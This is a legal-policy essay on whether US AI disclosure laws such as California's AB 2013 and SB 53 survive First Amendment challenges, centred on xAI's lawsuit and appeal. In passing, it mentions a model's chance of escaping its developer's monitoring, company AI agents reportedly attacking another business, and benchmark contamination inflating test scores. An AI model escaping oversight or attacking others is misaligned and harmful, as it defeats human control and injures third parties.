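AB 2013 requires a developer to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before it offers a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to the public in California. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 but applies to systems released since the start of 2022, as Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law covers free products and does not exempt small companies.

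Long excerpts from Bernal's ruling appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors. They include the twelve topics that a summary must cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a general range;
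- the types of data points;
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
- the period of collection, and whether it is continuing;
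- the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
- whether development involved synthetic data, meaning data that someone generated for the purpose instead of collecting it from the real world.

The law exempts three kinds of system: those used solely for security and integrity, those used solely to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and national security, military or defence systems available only to a federal entity.

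AB 2013 doesn't require a developer to reveal its model's weights, its architecture or the full contents of its datasets, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. The law has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices.

Most of the topics require only records, but two require a developer to explain what its datasets are for and why it cleaned them. Those explanations are closer to the "reasons" that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp.* They will usually be uncontroversial, such as that duplicates and spam make models worse. But a developer that had filtered out extremist posts, or rewritten encyclopaedia articles it considered slanted, would have to say so and explain why, and some of its customers would feel strongly about the explanation.

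### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from a policy group that supports the law. California declined to rule out enforcing the law against xAI. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal found this enough of a threat for the company to sue without waiting for a penalty.

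xAI made its original arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On speech, it challenged the law only as it applied to xAI, so it didn't have to meet *Moody*'s requirements for facial challenges. It argued that AB 2013 is content-based because it makes a developer publish particular information, and that the law isn't valid just because that information is factual. On this last point it relied mainly on *Riley*, which held that North Carolina could not make fundraisers state a percentage that nobody disputed.

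xAI also accused California of favouring some viewpoints over others, partly because of the exemptions. On this argument, the state lets developers of security and military models keep their data secret but not developers of models for creative writing, and so treats some ideas as more important than others. This is a weak argument. The exemptions depend on what a system does, and a company that sells aircraft software has no particular viewpoint in common with the Pentagon. They do show that California thought publishing training data could sometimes be harmful, which xAI used in its separate claim about trade secrets.

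xAI's better evidence of viewpoint discrimination was a Senate committee's analysis of the bill, which said that transparency about training data helps to "identify and mitigate biases". xAI inferred that California wanted to influence what chatbots say by exposing what they learned from. If that were the law's purpose, AB 2013 would look rather like the platform laws, where the Ninth Circuit worried that a duty to report would push companies to change what they published.

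xAI argued finally that the summaries would be useless to consumers. People judge a model by how well it works, it said, and few of them could tell from the size or source of a dataset whether one model was better than another. The real beneficiaries would be rivals looking for good data. xAI pointed out that it already publishes "model cards", short documents about how its models perform, and argued that test reports from developers or outside certifiers are far more useful than information about inputs. In the part of the motion about trade secrets, it complained that AB 2013 doesn't even make developers warn the public about the risks of their products.

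California could quote that complaint in defence of SB 53, which does require test results and risk assessments. But a risk warning is much more likely than a list of datasets to count as a compelled opinion.

### Why Bernal treated the summaries as product information

Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. They don't propose a sale, and xAI wouldn't be publishing them for profit, since it would rather not publish them at all. They might well have counted as non-commercial under the *Bolger* factors alone.

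Bernal avoided that result partly by relying on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about an Oregon law that required drug manufacturers to report information to a state agency, which published whatever was not a trade secret. The judges observed that the traditional tests for commercial speech grew out of disputes over advertising. In passages quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label, the judges called those tests inapt for reports that companies write because the law requires them. They also noted that courts often treat a product disclosure as commercial even when it hurts the company's business.

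This reasoning could matter a good deal for SB 53. In the Design Code case, the Ninth Circuit treated the lack of a clear economic motive as a sign that the impact assessments were not commercial speech. After *Stolfi*, a state can reply that hardly any compelled disclosure has such a motive.

Bernal also thought the summaries would tell people something about an actual or potential transaction, because people could use them to decide whether to use xAI's model, or rely on its output, instead of another company's. For example, someone might want to know whether a model had been trained on certain medical data before trusting it with a medical question, which Bernal did not consider political. Other customers might avoid a model because they thought its data was politically slanted. He wrote that this was one of many ways to choose a product and that customers were entitled to use it.

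Bernal's reasoning relies heavily on the disclosure's usefulness to customers, but Judge Smith wrote in *X Corp.* that usefulness to customers doesn't make a disclosure commercial. Bernal's reasoning can still hold, because training data, unlike a manager's politics, goes into the product and shapes how it behaves. Bernal also thought *X Corp.* easy to distinguish, since AB 2013 doesn't make a developer restate its practices in terms of controversial categories the state has chosen.

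Bernal's answer to the argument about bias was less complete. He noted that the passage xAI relied on, about data "riddled with" biases, came from a labour federation's argument for the bill, not from a legislator. He added that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to control what models say. This addresses the harshest quotation, but not the milder sentence about identifying and mitigating biases. That sentence comes from another part of the committee's analysis, and California's own supporters cite it as one of the law's purposes.

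Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered the point more directly by arguing that bias in data is mostly a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will be wrong about Sundays, and a diagnostic model trained on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. A customer would certainly want to know about such gaps, but people also call a chatbot biased when they dislike its politics. The statute is easier to defend than its history, since a developer can complete the summary without saying whether its data is biased in either sense.

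### Why he chose the harder test

Bernal found the speech commercial and said he might be inclined to think the summaries met the conditions of the *Zauderer* test. He still applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, because AB 2013 was "even further afield" from the misleading advertising that gave rise to the more lenient *Zauderer* test.

He does not seem to have been free to do this, because the Ninth Circuit had rejected the deception-only reading in both the phone radiation and the sugary drink cases. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology made this argument on appeal and added one from *Moody*. When the Supreme Court sent that case back, it told the lower courts to ask whether the duty to explain content moderation would unduly burden expression. It cited *Zauderer*, even though the explanations in that case did not correct any misleading advertisement.

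California still won the ruling under the test the court chose, but that test gave the state more to prove. On whether the summaries served a substantial interest, Bernal found it incredible that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about a model's training data, as xAI contended. But he acknowledged that later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for important consumer decisions, or that AB 2013 demands more than transparency requires. He also repeated the rule that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough, and left open whether California could show that it wanted more than transparency for its own sake.

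He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*. An injunction requires a likelihood, so he denied it.

That last step is the part of the ruling most open to attack. In a speech case, a company seeking an injunction must first plausibly show that the law burdens its speech. The state must then justify the law, just as it would at trial. Bernal counted the thin evidence against xAI, but California was arguably the side with too little evidence on whether the law was well tailored. The Ninth Circuit could correct this without disturbing his analysis of commercial speech.

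xAI's other claims failed too. Bernal held that the phrase "high-level summary" was probably clear enough, since a precise list of topics follows it, although the company had complained that it couldn't tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages. According to PPC Land, he found the claim that California was taking xAI's trade secrets too abstract.

### How much does a summary tell anyone?

Some developers have already complied, and their disclosures help both sides. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad sources, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary is similar. Neither tells an illustrator whether the company's model was trained on a particular drawing.

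Summaries this general are unlikely to be much of a burden. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology noted that xAI had called the cost of the law economically devastating, then published a disclosure and stayed in business, with a recent valuation of $250 billion. It also seems unlikely that a rival could copy Grok after reading that xAI uses public internet data.

But a summary that reveals nothing useful to competitors may not help customers much either. If nearly every developer says it trained on the public internet, licensed material and synthetic data, customers can't use the answers to choose between them. California could require more detail, which would make the summaries more useful but also strengthen xAI's complaint about trade secrets. This tradeoff would hardly matter under the Zauderer test, because a modest benefit can justify a modest burden. Under *Central Hudson*,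 however, the state has to show that the law directly advances its interest, which is hard to do with vague answers.

xAI has a matching difficulty. According to the nonprofit, its lawyers were happy to compare training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when they were arguing about trade secrets. A recipe can be a secret, but the law has made food companies list their ingredients for a long time. The comparison therefore supports California on the speech claim, at least for a list as general as the ones developers have published.

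### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Its main argument is that speech is commercial only if it does no more than propose a transaction. If the court accepts that, strict scrutiny follows and California will probably lose.

The Supreme Court has used that definition, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology found that xAI left out a word when quoting it. In the case xAI cites, the Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" this way. The word "usually" matters because the Ninth Circuit has several times treated speech outside the narrow definition as commercial, including phone warnings and drug reports, and a three-judge panel can't overrule those decisions.

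xAI also tried to distinguish *Stolfi*. The Oregon law made companies report to the government, it argued, while AB 2013 makes them address the public directly. The nonprofit replied that Oregon published most of what it received, so the public read it anyway. That is a fair answer about the effect on readers. It's less complete about the effect on the speaker, since a company may reasonably care more about what appears on its own website than about what a state agency posts.

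California answered in July that information to help consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). According to Law360, the state also said the law advances an important interest in transparency for the public. The first argument probably deserves more weight, since neither *X Corp.* nor Bernal's ruling gives much credit to transparency for its own sake.

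The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, was one of several groups that filed briefs supporting the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate. It says AB 2013 meets this standard because the law informs users and seems to put no undue burden on what xAI can say. The institute's support makes it harder for xAI to present the case as a conflict between free speech and regulation.

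The institute also wants people to be able to make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". That reason is attractive, but it could hurt the state's case in the Ninth Circuit. A disclosure is commercial because it gives consumers information. The more a report is meant to inform citizens about a public question, the more it resembles the reports the court blocked in 2024.

AI researchers, CAIDP and another AI policy association made a more practical argument to the court in a brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They argued that hidden training data can conceal benchmark contamination, which happens when a test's questions or answers are already in the data a model learned from. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers before. This is probably the best link between AB 2013 and safety,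 because a law that makes companies publish test scores is less useful if nobody can tell whether the model was trained on the test. However, a high-level summary of the training data may be too general to reveal contamination.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed a brief on behalf of itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups. It offered the court several state interests besides consumer protection, such as privacy and preventing child abuse. Researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in widely used training datasets, and models can sometimes repeat private details from their training data. These interests are much weightier than curiosity, but the disclosures AB 2013 requires serve some of them better than others. The law explicitly requires disclosure about personal information but not about illegal images, so a developer would reveal those only indirectly,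 by naming a dataset that others know contains them.

The nonprofit says xAI has dropped its argument that the summaries are controversial or not factual. If so, the appeal depends on whether the summaries are commercial speech and which test applies. The answer to either question would also apply to other laws.

### Where does the power end?

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information stops, according to Popular AI, which cites a Reuters report. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends.

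Forrest asks the right question, and existing cases suggest some limits California could offer. The required information should be about the product itself, the company should already have it or be able to look it up, and providing it shouldn't require an opinion on a disputed subject. AB 2013 fits fairly comfortably within those limits, except perhaps for its two questions about purpose. SB 53's risk summaries don't, so a lawyer defending AB 2013 can win by proposing limits that SB 53 fails to meet.

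The court issued its climate ruling in *Sanchez* nine days before the hearing, too late for either side to discuss it in the main briefs. On the whole, the ruling should help California. If disclosures of a company's fuel and electricity emissions are commercial speech because they tell investors about its operations, then disclosures of a chatbot's training data, which tell users about the chatbot, should be too. xAI might compare its data to Scope 3 emissions, since much of it comes from other people. But a developer gathered the data itself or paid someone for it, and doesn't have to guess what a supplier's supplier did.

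*Sanchez* helps California less on the question of proof, because the state has no studies, comparable to the emissions studies in that case, showing that people choose AI models more wisely after reading about their datasets.

### What each outcome would mean for other AI laws

A ruling that the summaries are not commercial speech would hurt the states most. AB 2013 would face strict scrutiny and probably lose, and lawyers would immediately use the opinion against SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports a fear that nearly any disclosure law could then be at risk, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That fear is somewhat overstated, because the panel would have to explain why a list of data sources deserves more protection than a warning about phone radiation or a figure for carbon emissions, and its explanation would probably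 limit the ruling. It might rely on the legislature's interest in bias, which has no equivalent in a law about cyberattacks. Even so, a developer that can refuse to disclose its data sources could make a strong case for refusing to publish test scores.

The court could instead agree with Bernal that the speech is commercial and that *Central Hudson* applies. States could then still require companies to disclose facts about AI models, but they would need evidence that each disclosure does some good, and companies would have more reason to sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could cause laws to go in and out of effect unpredictably. Delay matters more for AI than for most products, because a report on a model is of little use once its developer has replaced it.

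If the judges in xAI's appeal apply the Zauderer test, the factual parts of SB 53 and of the transparency bill in Congress would be fairly secure. That ruling would protect SB 53's risk summaries less, because the appeal doesn't raise whether an estimate of catastrophic risk is factual or uncontroversial.

The judges could also decide the case without saying much about speech in general. They could hold that Bernal was entitled to refuse an injunction on such thin evidence, or that AB 2013 would pass even intermediate scrutiny, as the majority held of the emissions rules in *Sanchez*. Or they could rule for xAI on its trade secrets. That would threaten other AI laws less than a win on speech, because SB 53, unlike AB 2013, lets companies redact trade secrets. LawAI, the research institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, also thinks the speech claim is potentially the broader challenge to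 disclosure laws.

The losing side can ask a larger panel or the Supreme Court to take the case. Three weeks after Bernal's ruling, xAI filed a brief at the Supreme Court in another party's appeal from the Ninth Circuit. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the justices to hear that appeal and argued that compelled speech typically calls for strict scrutiny. The company evidently wants a rule that covers much more than training data.

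### A second suit, in Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act, SB 24-205, the law on algorithmic discrimination that President Trump's executive order had singled out. Before any court had ruled on the suit, the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the trade association NetChoice called the act's requirements "vague and amorphous" and said they chill protected speech.

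Colorado's act, as enacted in 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. A developer had to publish a statement on how it managed known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and tell the attorney general when it discovered such risks. Businesses that used the systems also had to assess these risks.

A compelled-speech claim against the duties in Colorado's act is considerably stronger than the one against AB 2013. A developer can list its datasets without deciding whether they are biased, but Colorado's act required it to decide which differences in treatment might amount to discrimination and how likely they were. The act's definition of discrimination also excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A company could therefore argue that Colorado had taken a side in a political dispute and then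 made developers assess their products on the state's terms, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit objected to in *X Corp.* But Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, where judges don't have to follow that case or any Ninth Circuit decision on AB 2013.

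## Do confidential reports, audits or rules on conduct avoid the problem?

Some of these approaches avoid the compelled-speech problem. A state can probably order an AI developer to run safety tests and keep the results, and officials can publish their own conclusions about a model. Confidential reports are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the Ninth Circuit blocked the Design Code's assessments even though the state had to keep them private. Under all these approaches, the company doesn't have to address the public, so people outside government usually learn less about the risk, or learn about it only after something has gone wrong.

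### Reports that only officials read

Businesses must regularly tell the government things they would rather keep private. They file tax returns, and makers of medical devices report injuries to the FDA. Hardly anyone thinks of these duties as compelled speech.

One hedge fund, Full Value Advisors, did object. Federal law requires investment managers with at least $100 million in securities to report their holdings to the SEC every quarter, and the SEC publishes the reports unless it grants an exemption. Full Value Advisors bought stakes in companies to press their management for changes. It feared that publicity would push up the share prices of its targets, and it objected even to telling the SEC.

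In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Janice Rogers Brown did not decide whether the SEC could publish the fund's holdings, because it might still keep them confidential. She rejected the fund's objection to disclosing them to the SEC itself. The SEC was the only audience, and it wanted the information to regulate a market rather than to manipulate public debate, so the rule only had to be a rational way to regulate that market. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fund's appeal (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*). Brown was deeply suspicious of compelled labels and wrote the main dissent in the meat-label case three years later, but she saw little wrong with a confidential filing.

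A list of shares only states facts, though. Managers who wanted temporary confidentiality also had to describe their investment strategy and explain why publication would do harm. That takes some judgment, but they did it to obtain a benefit. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state and offers them nothing in return.

Companies that object to confidential filings have a stronger precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities give the attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) notes that state law required officials to keep the names confidential. But the attorney general's office accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the filings online.

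The Ninth Circuit had earlier let the state collect the forms as long as it did not publish them. The Supreme Court struck the rule down altogether, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny," which requires the state to show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest, and to tailor the rule narrowly. Unlike strict scrutiny, it does not require the least restrictive means. Only two other justices agreed that this was the right test for every such case. California failed the test because it collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities every year but almost never used them to start an investigation, and it could ask a particular charity for names when it needed them.

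Exacting scrutiny protects people who might face threats if others learned that they had joined or supported a group. An AI developer's risk summary doesn't expose anyone to that risk, so the test probably doesn't apply. But Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the 2021 ruling could reach beyond charities, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021), and the Ninth Circuit has cited it against the Design Code. California should therefore be able to show that someone in its Office of Emergency Services reads the summaries and acts on them. If nobody reads them, its case will look much like the one it lost in 2021.

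### Oregon's drug prices

The best support for confidential AI reports comes from *Stolfi*, the drug-price case that helped California against xAI. The Oregon law in *Stolfi* applied to drugs that cost at least $100 a month and had risen in price by 10 percent or more in a year. Manufacturers had to report their costs, their profits and the "factors that contributed to the price increase."

Judge Lucy Koh, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), thought that courts should apply strict scrutiny to required reports to the government only when the report forces a company to make a political or ideological statement. She relied partly on *Riley*, where the Supreme Court told North Carolina that it could collect fundraisers' financial reports and publish them itself. That advice would make little sense if collecting the reports triggered strict scrutiny too.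 Koh also thought her approach explained the 2024 platform rulings, since deciding what counts as hate speech or as harmful to children is political.

Later panels don't have to follow the approach, because she did not adopt it. The speech that Oregon's law required counted as commercial, and the law survived intermediate scrutiny, so it would have passed either way. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, thought that a company's reasons for its prices were not commercial speech and that Oregon could not force companies to reveal them.

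In an SB 53 internal-use summary, a developer might state that its model has a small chance of escaping the developer's monitoring. That is certainly an opinion, but it doesn't seem to be an ideological one under Koh's approach. Koh also said that a manufacturer gives no opinion when it reports, "as a matter of historical fact," what it considered in setting a price. California could similarly describe the summaries as reports of conclusions that the developer has already reached. *Sanchez* could hurt the state's case, because the court there called climate-risk forecasts politically fraught. Those forecasts were public, but the court's description of the subject did not depend on who would read them.

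The Supreme Court may soon decide how much of this holds. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government whether to hear the drug manufacturers' appeal, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, counts about a dozen such requests a term and cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 percent of those cases. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* still listed the petition as pending in September.

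In its brief supporting the manufacturers, xAI argued that the lenient tests for commercial speech shouldn't apply when a company isn't speaking. Otherwise, it said, a state could make Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag. That's a reasonable worry about public disclosures. But if strict scrutiny applied to every report that a company has to file when it isn't otherwise speaking, the justices would need to explain why it didn't also apply to tax returns.

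Even if confidential filing requirements survive a compelled-speech challenge, the public learns very little from the filings. SB 53 exempts its internal-use summaries from the public records law. Oregon's statute lets the state publish even a trade secret when the public interest requires it, but Koh noted that the state had never done so. According to the manufacturers' association, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports by December 2023. Officials who read a worrying report can still investigate or warn people, so these reports are useful mainly to a government that is willing to act.

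### Rules about what a company does

A legislature can also regulate the developer's conduct rather than its speech. The main authority for this is *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and argued that helping its recruiters compelled them to speak. They would have to send e-mails, for instance, about when and where a recruiter would be on campus.

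The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the schools. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the e-mails were compelled statements of fact, but thought they were "plainly incidental" to a rule about access. He also doubted that anyone would think a school agreed with every recruiter in its interview rooms.

Suppose a state ordered developers to ask each new model 500 specified virology questions, with its safeguards switched off, and to keep the answers for five years. The developer would have to run a procedure and store the output, but would not have to tell anyone what the answers meant. Banks have had to keep records of their customers' transactions since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1974.

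Some duties that a statute describes as conduct still compel speech. The word "assess" is especially risky, because an order to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe and write it down calls for an opinion, even if the company never shares the document. Placing such reports among rules about data did not save the Design Code. A state that wants to rely on *Rumsfeld* should specify the procedure and leave the interpretation to whoever reads the results.

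Developers might also object that a model's answers are themselves speech. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If other courts hold that it is, a rule that only requires testing should still withstand the objection, since it doesn't restrict the model's answers. A rule that forbids releasing a model until it stops giving certain answers would be harder to defend, particularly against a developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

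Even then the state might win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice as a restriction on speech when the help consisted of words. It reviewed the ban closely but upheld it because of the danger. A state could use similar reasoning to defend a rule against releasing models that give expert help with nerve agents, although Congress and the State Department had much firmer evidence about the groups in that case than anyone has about the next model.

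The First Amendment therefore gives a legislature more freedom to require safeguards than to make a company disclose how risky it thinks its AI is, just as it left California freer to regulate emissions than to require climate forecasts. But laws requiring safeguards are harder to pass, and California and New York both settled for transparency laws.

Rules on testing and records ensure that the evidence exists, though they don't inform the public by themselves. A company that must keep named test logs would find it harder to respond to a subpoena with as little information as California says OpenAI provided.

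### Testing by the state

Courts that strike down a compelled warning often tell the government to deliver the message itself, as they did in the pregnancy-centre and glyphosate cases. The free speech clause restricts what a government can make other people say, but places very little restriction on the government's own speech. A state health department may therefore declare that a model is dangerous, even if that judgment is subjective and controversial.

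The federal government has long rated cars in this way, buying new ones, crashing them and publishing star ratings. Similarly, in September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and criticised their security. The center needed no disclosure law to do this, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models.

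Most leading American developers don't. An official with an ordinary customer account can test a released model behind its safeguards, but can't see how the model behaves without them. The official also can't test a system the company uses only in-house, which may be more worrying. A state would need a law giving its inspectors access.

An access law raises different constitutional questions. The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not make a hotel hand over its guest register without first giving the owner a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A developer might also claim that the state had taken its trade secrets. Legislators can deal with both problems fairly easily, by providing for that review and by keeping the weights on the company's own computers.

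The public could learn more from state testing than from SB 53, because state inspectors have no product to sell. But few states employ people who could evaluate a frontier model. Officials can also reach poorly supported conclusions, as a court found the EPA did on glyphosate, or withhold results that embarrass them.

### Audits by outsiders

A state without its own experts could require developers to hire independent auditors. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an annual audit. Hiring an auditor is conduct, and auditors choose to take the work, so an auditor who concludes that a company's safeguards are weak is not giving a compelled opinion.

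The First Amendment problem arises when someone has to publish the report. If the law makes the developer post the auditor's criticism on its own website, the developer can cite *Pacific Gas & Electric*, the case about the utility's billing envelopes. California could reply that public companies already include an accountant's opinion in their annual reports. That comparison has some force, but those companies are selling shares, and accountants apply rules that the profession agreed on long ago. It would be safer for the auditor to send the report to the state and for the state to publish it, as the Court recommended in *Riley*.

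What the auditor is asked also matters. An auditor can check records to see whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. But deciding whether the model is acceptably safe is a risk judgment, and a developer might object that an audit of that merely makes it pay someone else to give the opinion the state wanted. I think a court would find this objection weaker than the one to SB 261, because readers can see that the opinion isn't the company's.

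An audit can give the public an assessment that doesn't come from the developer. It is less valuable if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason to soften any criticism.

### Penalties for claims a company chooses to make

A state can punish a company for false statements it chooses to make about safety. This doesn't compel speech, and the First Amendment has never protected fraud.

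*Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) shows how a fraud suit differs from compelled disclosure. A fundraising firm kept 85 cents of every dollar it raised for a veterans' charity. The state alleged that the firm told donors much of their money would go to the charity, and told at least one that the share was 90 percent or more. Under *Riley*, Illinois could not make the firm announce its fee, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state could sue it for lying about where the money went. The Court added that merely failing to volunteer the fee would not be fraud.

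An AI developer that advertises a model as unable to help with weapons, after its own tests showed the opposite, is in the same position as the fundraiser. A chief executive's essay about the future of humanity is a harder case, because it may not be commercial speech. California's courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, including statements in letters to newspapers and university presidents. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on it.

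SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may go too far because it can penalise a developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed what it said. That is probably fine for an advertisement, but a court might well require proof that the developer knew its statement was false if the statement contributed to public debate. In *Madigan*, the Court was reassured that Illinois had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knew its statement was false.

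A penalty for false safety claims doesn't apply to a company that says nothing, so it gives a cautious legal department a reason to make fewer safety claims and to fill the rest with qualifications. Lawsuits bring out facts that a company would never publish voluntarily, but California sued OpenAI only after the company's agents had attacked another business.

### Conditions on contracts and grants

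Governments buy a lot of AI, and as buyers they can insist on information that they can't demand as regulators. A state hospital system could refuse to buy a diagnostic model unless the developer supplied its test results and an estimate of how often the model would miss a tumour. A developer that objected would be free to sell to someone else.

The Supreme Court limited the government's power to attach speech conditions to funding in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each group adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups worked with sex workers and feared that the policy would drive them away. The Court struck down the condition 6–2. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished between conditions that define the programme the government is paying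 for and conditions that use the money to control what recipients say outside it. This condition was of the second kind, because a group that had to adopt the government's belief could not set that belief aside when it spent private money.

Justice Scalia replied in dissent that a government may reasonably prefer partners who share its aims. Roberts admitted that the line was not always clear. It usually should be clear for AI contracts. When a state buys an AI product, it may ask the developer about the product's risks in the use the state intends. It probably may not require the developer to announce on its website that frontier AI threatens humanity, or refuse to deal with companies that deny it.

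The government can also use contracts to punish a company for what it says. BCLP, a law firm that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes two suits over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute over how the military could use its models. The results so far conflict. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law.

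A purchasing condition applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, and their answers go to the government as the buyer. The public may see those answers later through a records request, unless the contract classifies them as trade secrets.

### The White House accord

Voluntary promises raise no First Amendment problem as long as they are voluntary. At the end of September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

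- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

The roadmap is the only part of the accord that involves saying anything in public, and it is a plan rather than a forecast. The accord would therefore be fairly easy to turn into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. An order to hire an auditor or convene a committee would regulate conduct, so companies would have much less to object to than they had in *Sanchez*.

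Officials can also turn a promise into compulsion without passing a law. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten to use their powers against a company in order to punish or suppress speech. The question is whether someone in the company's position could reasonably have understood the message as a threat. (The same department will administer New York's RAISE Act, so its staff have some reason to choose their words carefully.)

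*Vullo* concerned pressure to silence a speaker, but a threat that makes a company speak should fail for the same reason. A signatory could point out that the federal government is a large customer and had already shown, with Anthropic, that it would use its purchasing power against a developer. That alone probably isn't enough. The company would need evidence that an official tied a penalty to this accord, and it would have to be willing to sue an administration whose goodwill it wanted when it signed. The claim would also be weak for most of the commitments, because the government could have ordered companies to hire auditors.

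The accord may therefore be lawful and still give the public very little information. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that publicly claims to be complying when it isn't could face a deception suit, but outsiders would first have to discover that the claim was false.

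## Which AI risk disclosures could survive a court challenge?

A state can probably make AI developers publish the safety policies they already have, the results of specified tests, and reports of serious incidents. It probably can't make them state the odds of a catastrophe or display a warning about human extinction. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to summarize their own risk assessments, and it is much harder to predict whether courts would uphold that requirement. Courts in the Ninth Circuit now seem slightly more likely to strike it down than to uphold it.

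No court has ruled on either law, and no published analysis seems to have applied *Sanchez*, the November climate ruling, to them yet. Earlier commentary mostly concerned xAI's suit. LawAI warned that if courts accepted xAI's arguments, many SB 53 and RAISE requirements would be called into question. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer in July that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", but he still compared the case to an existential risk because an xAI victory would do so much damage.

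### An invented statute

Suppose a state passes a law for large frontier developers, as SB 53 defines them, with seven duties:

1. Publish any written safety framework the company has.
2. Publish each new model's results on tests that a state agency names.
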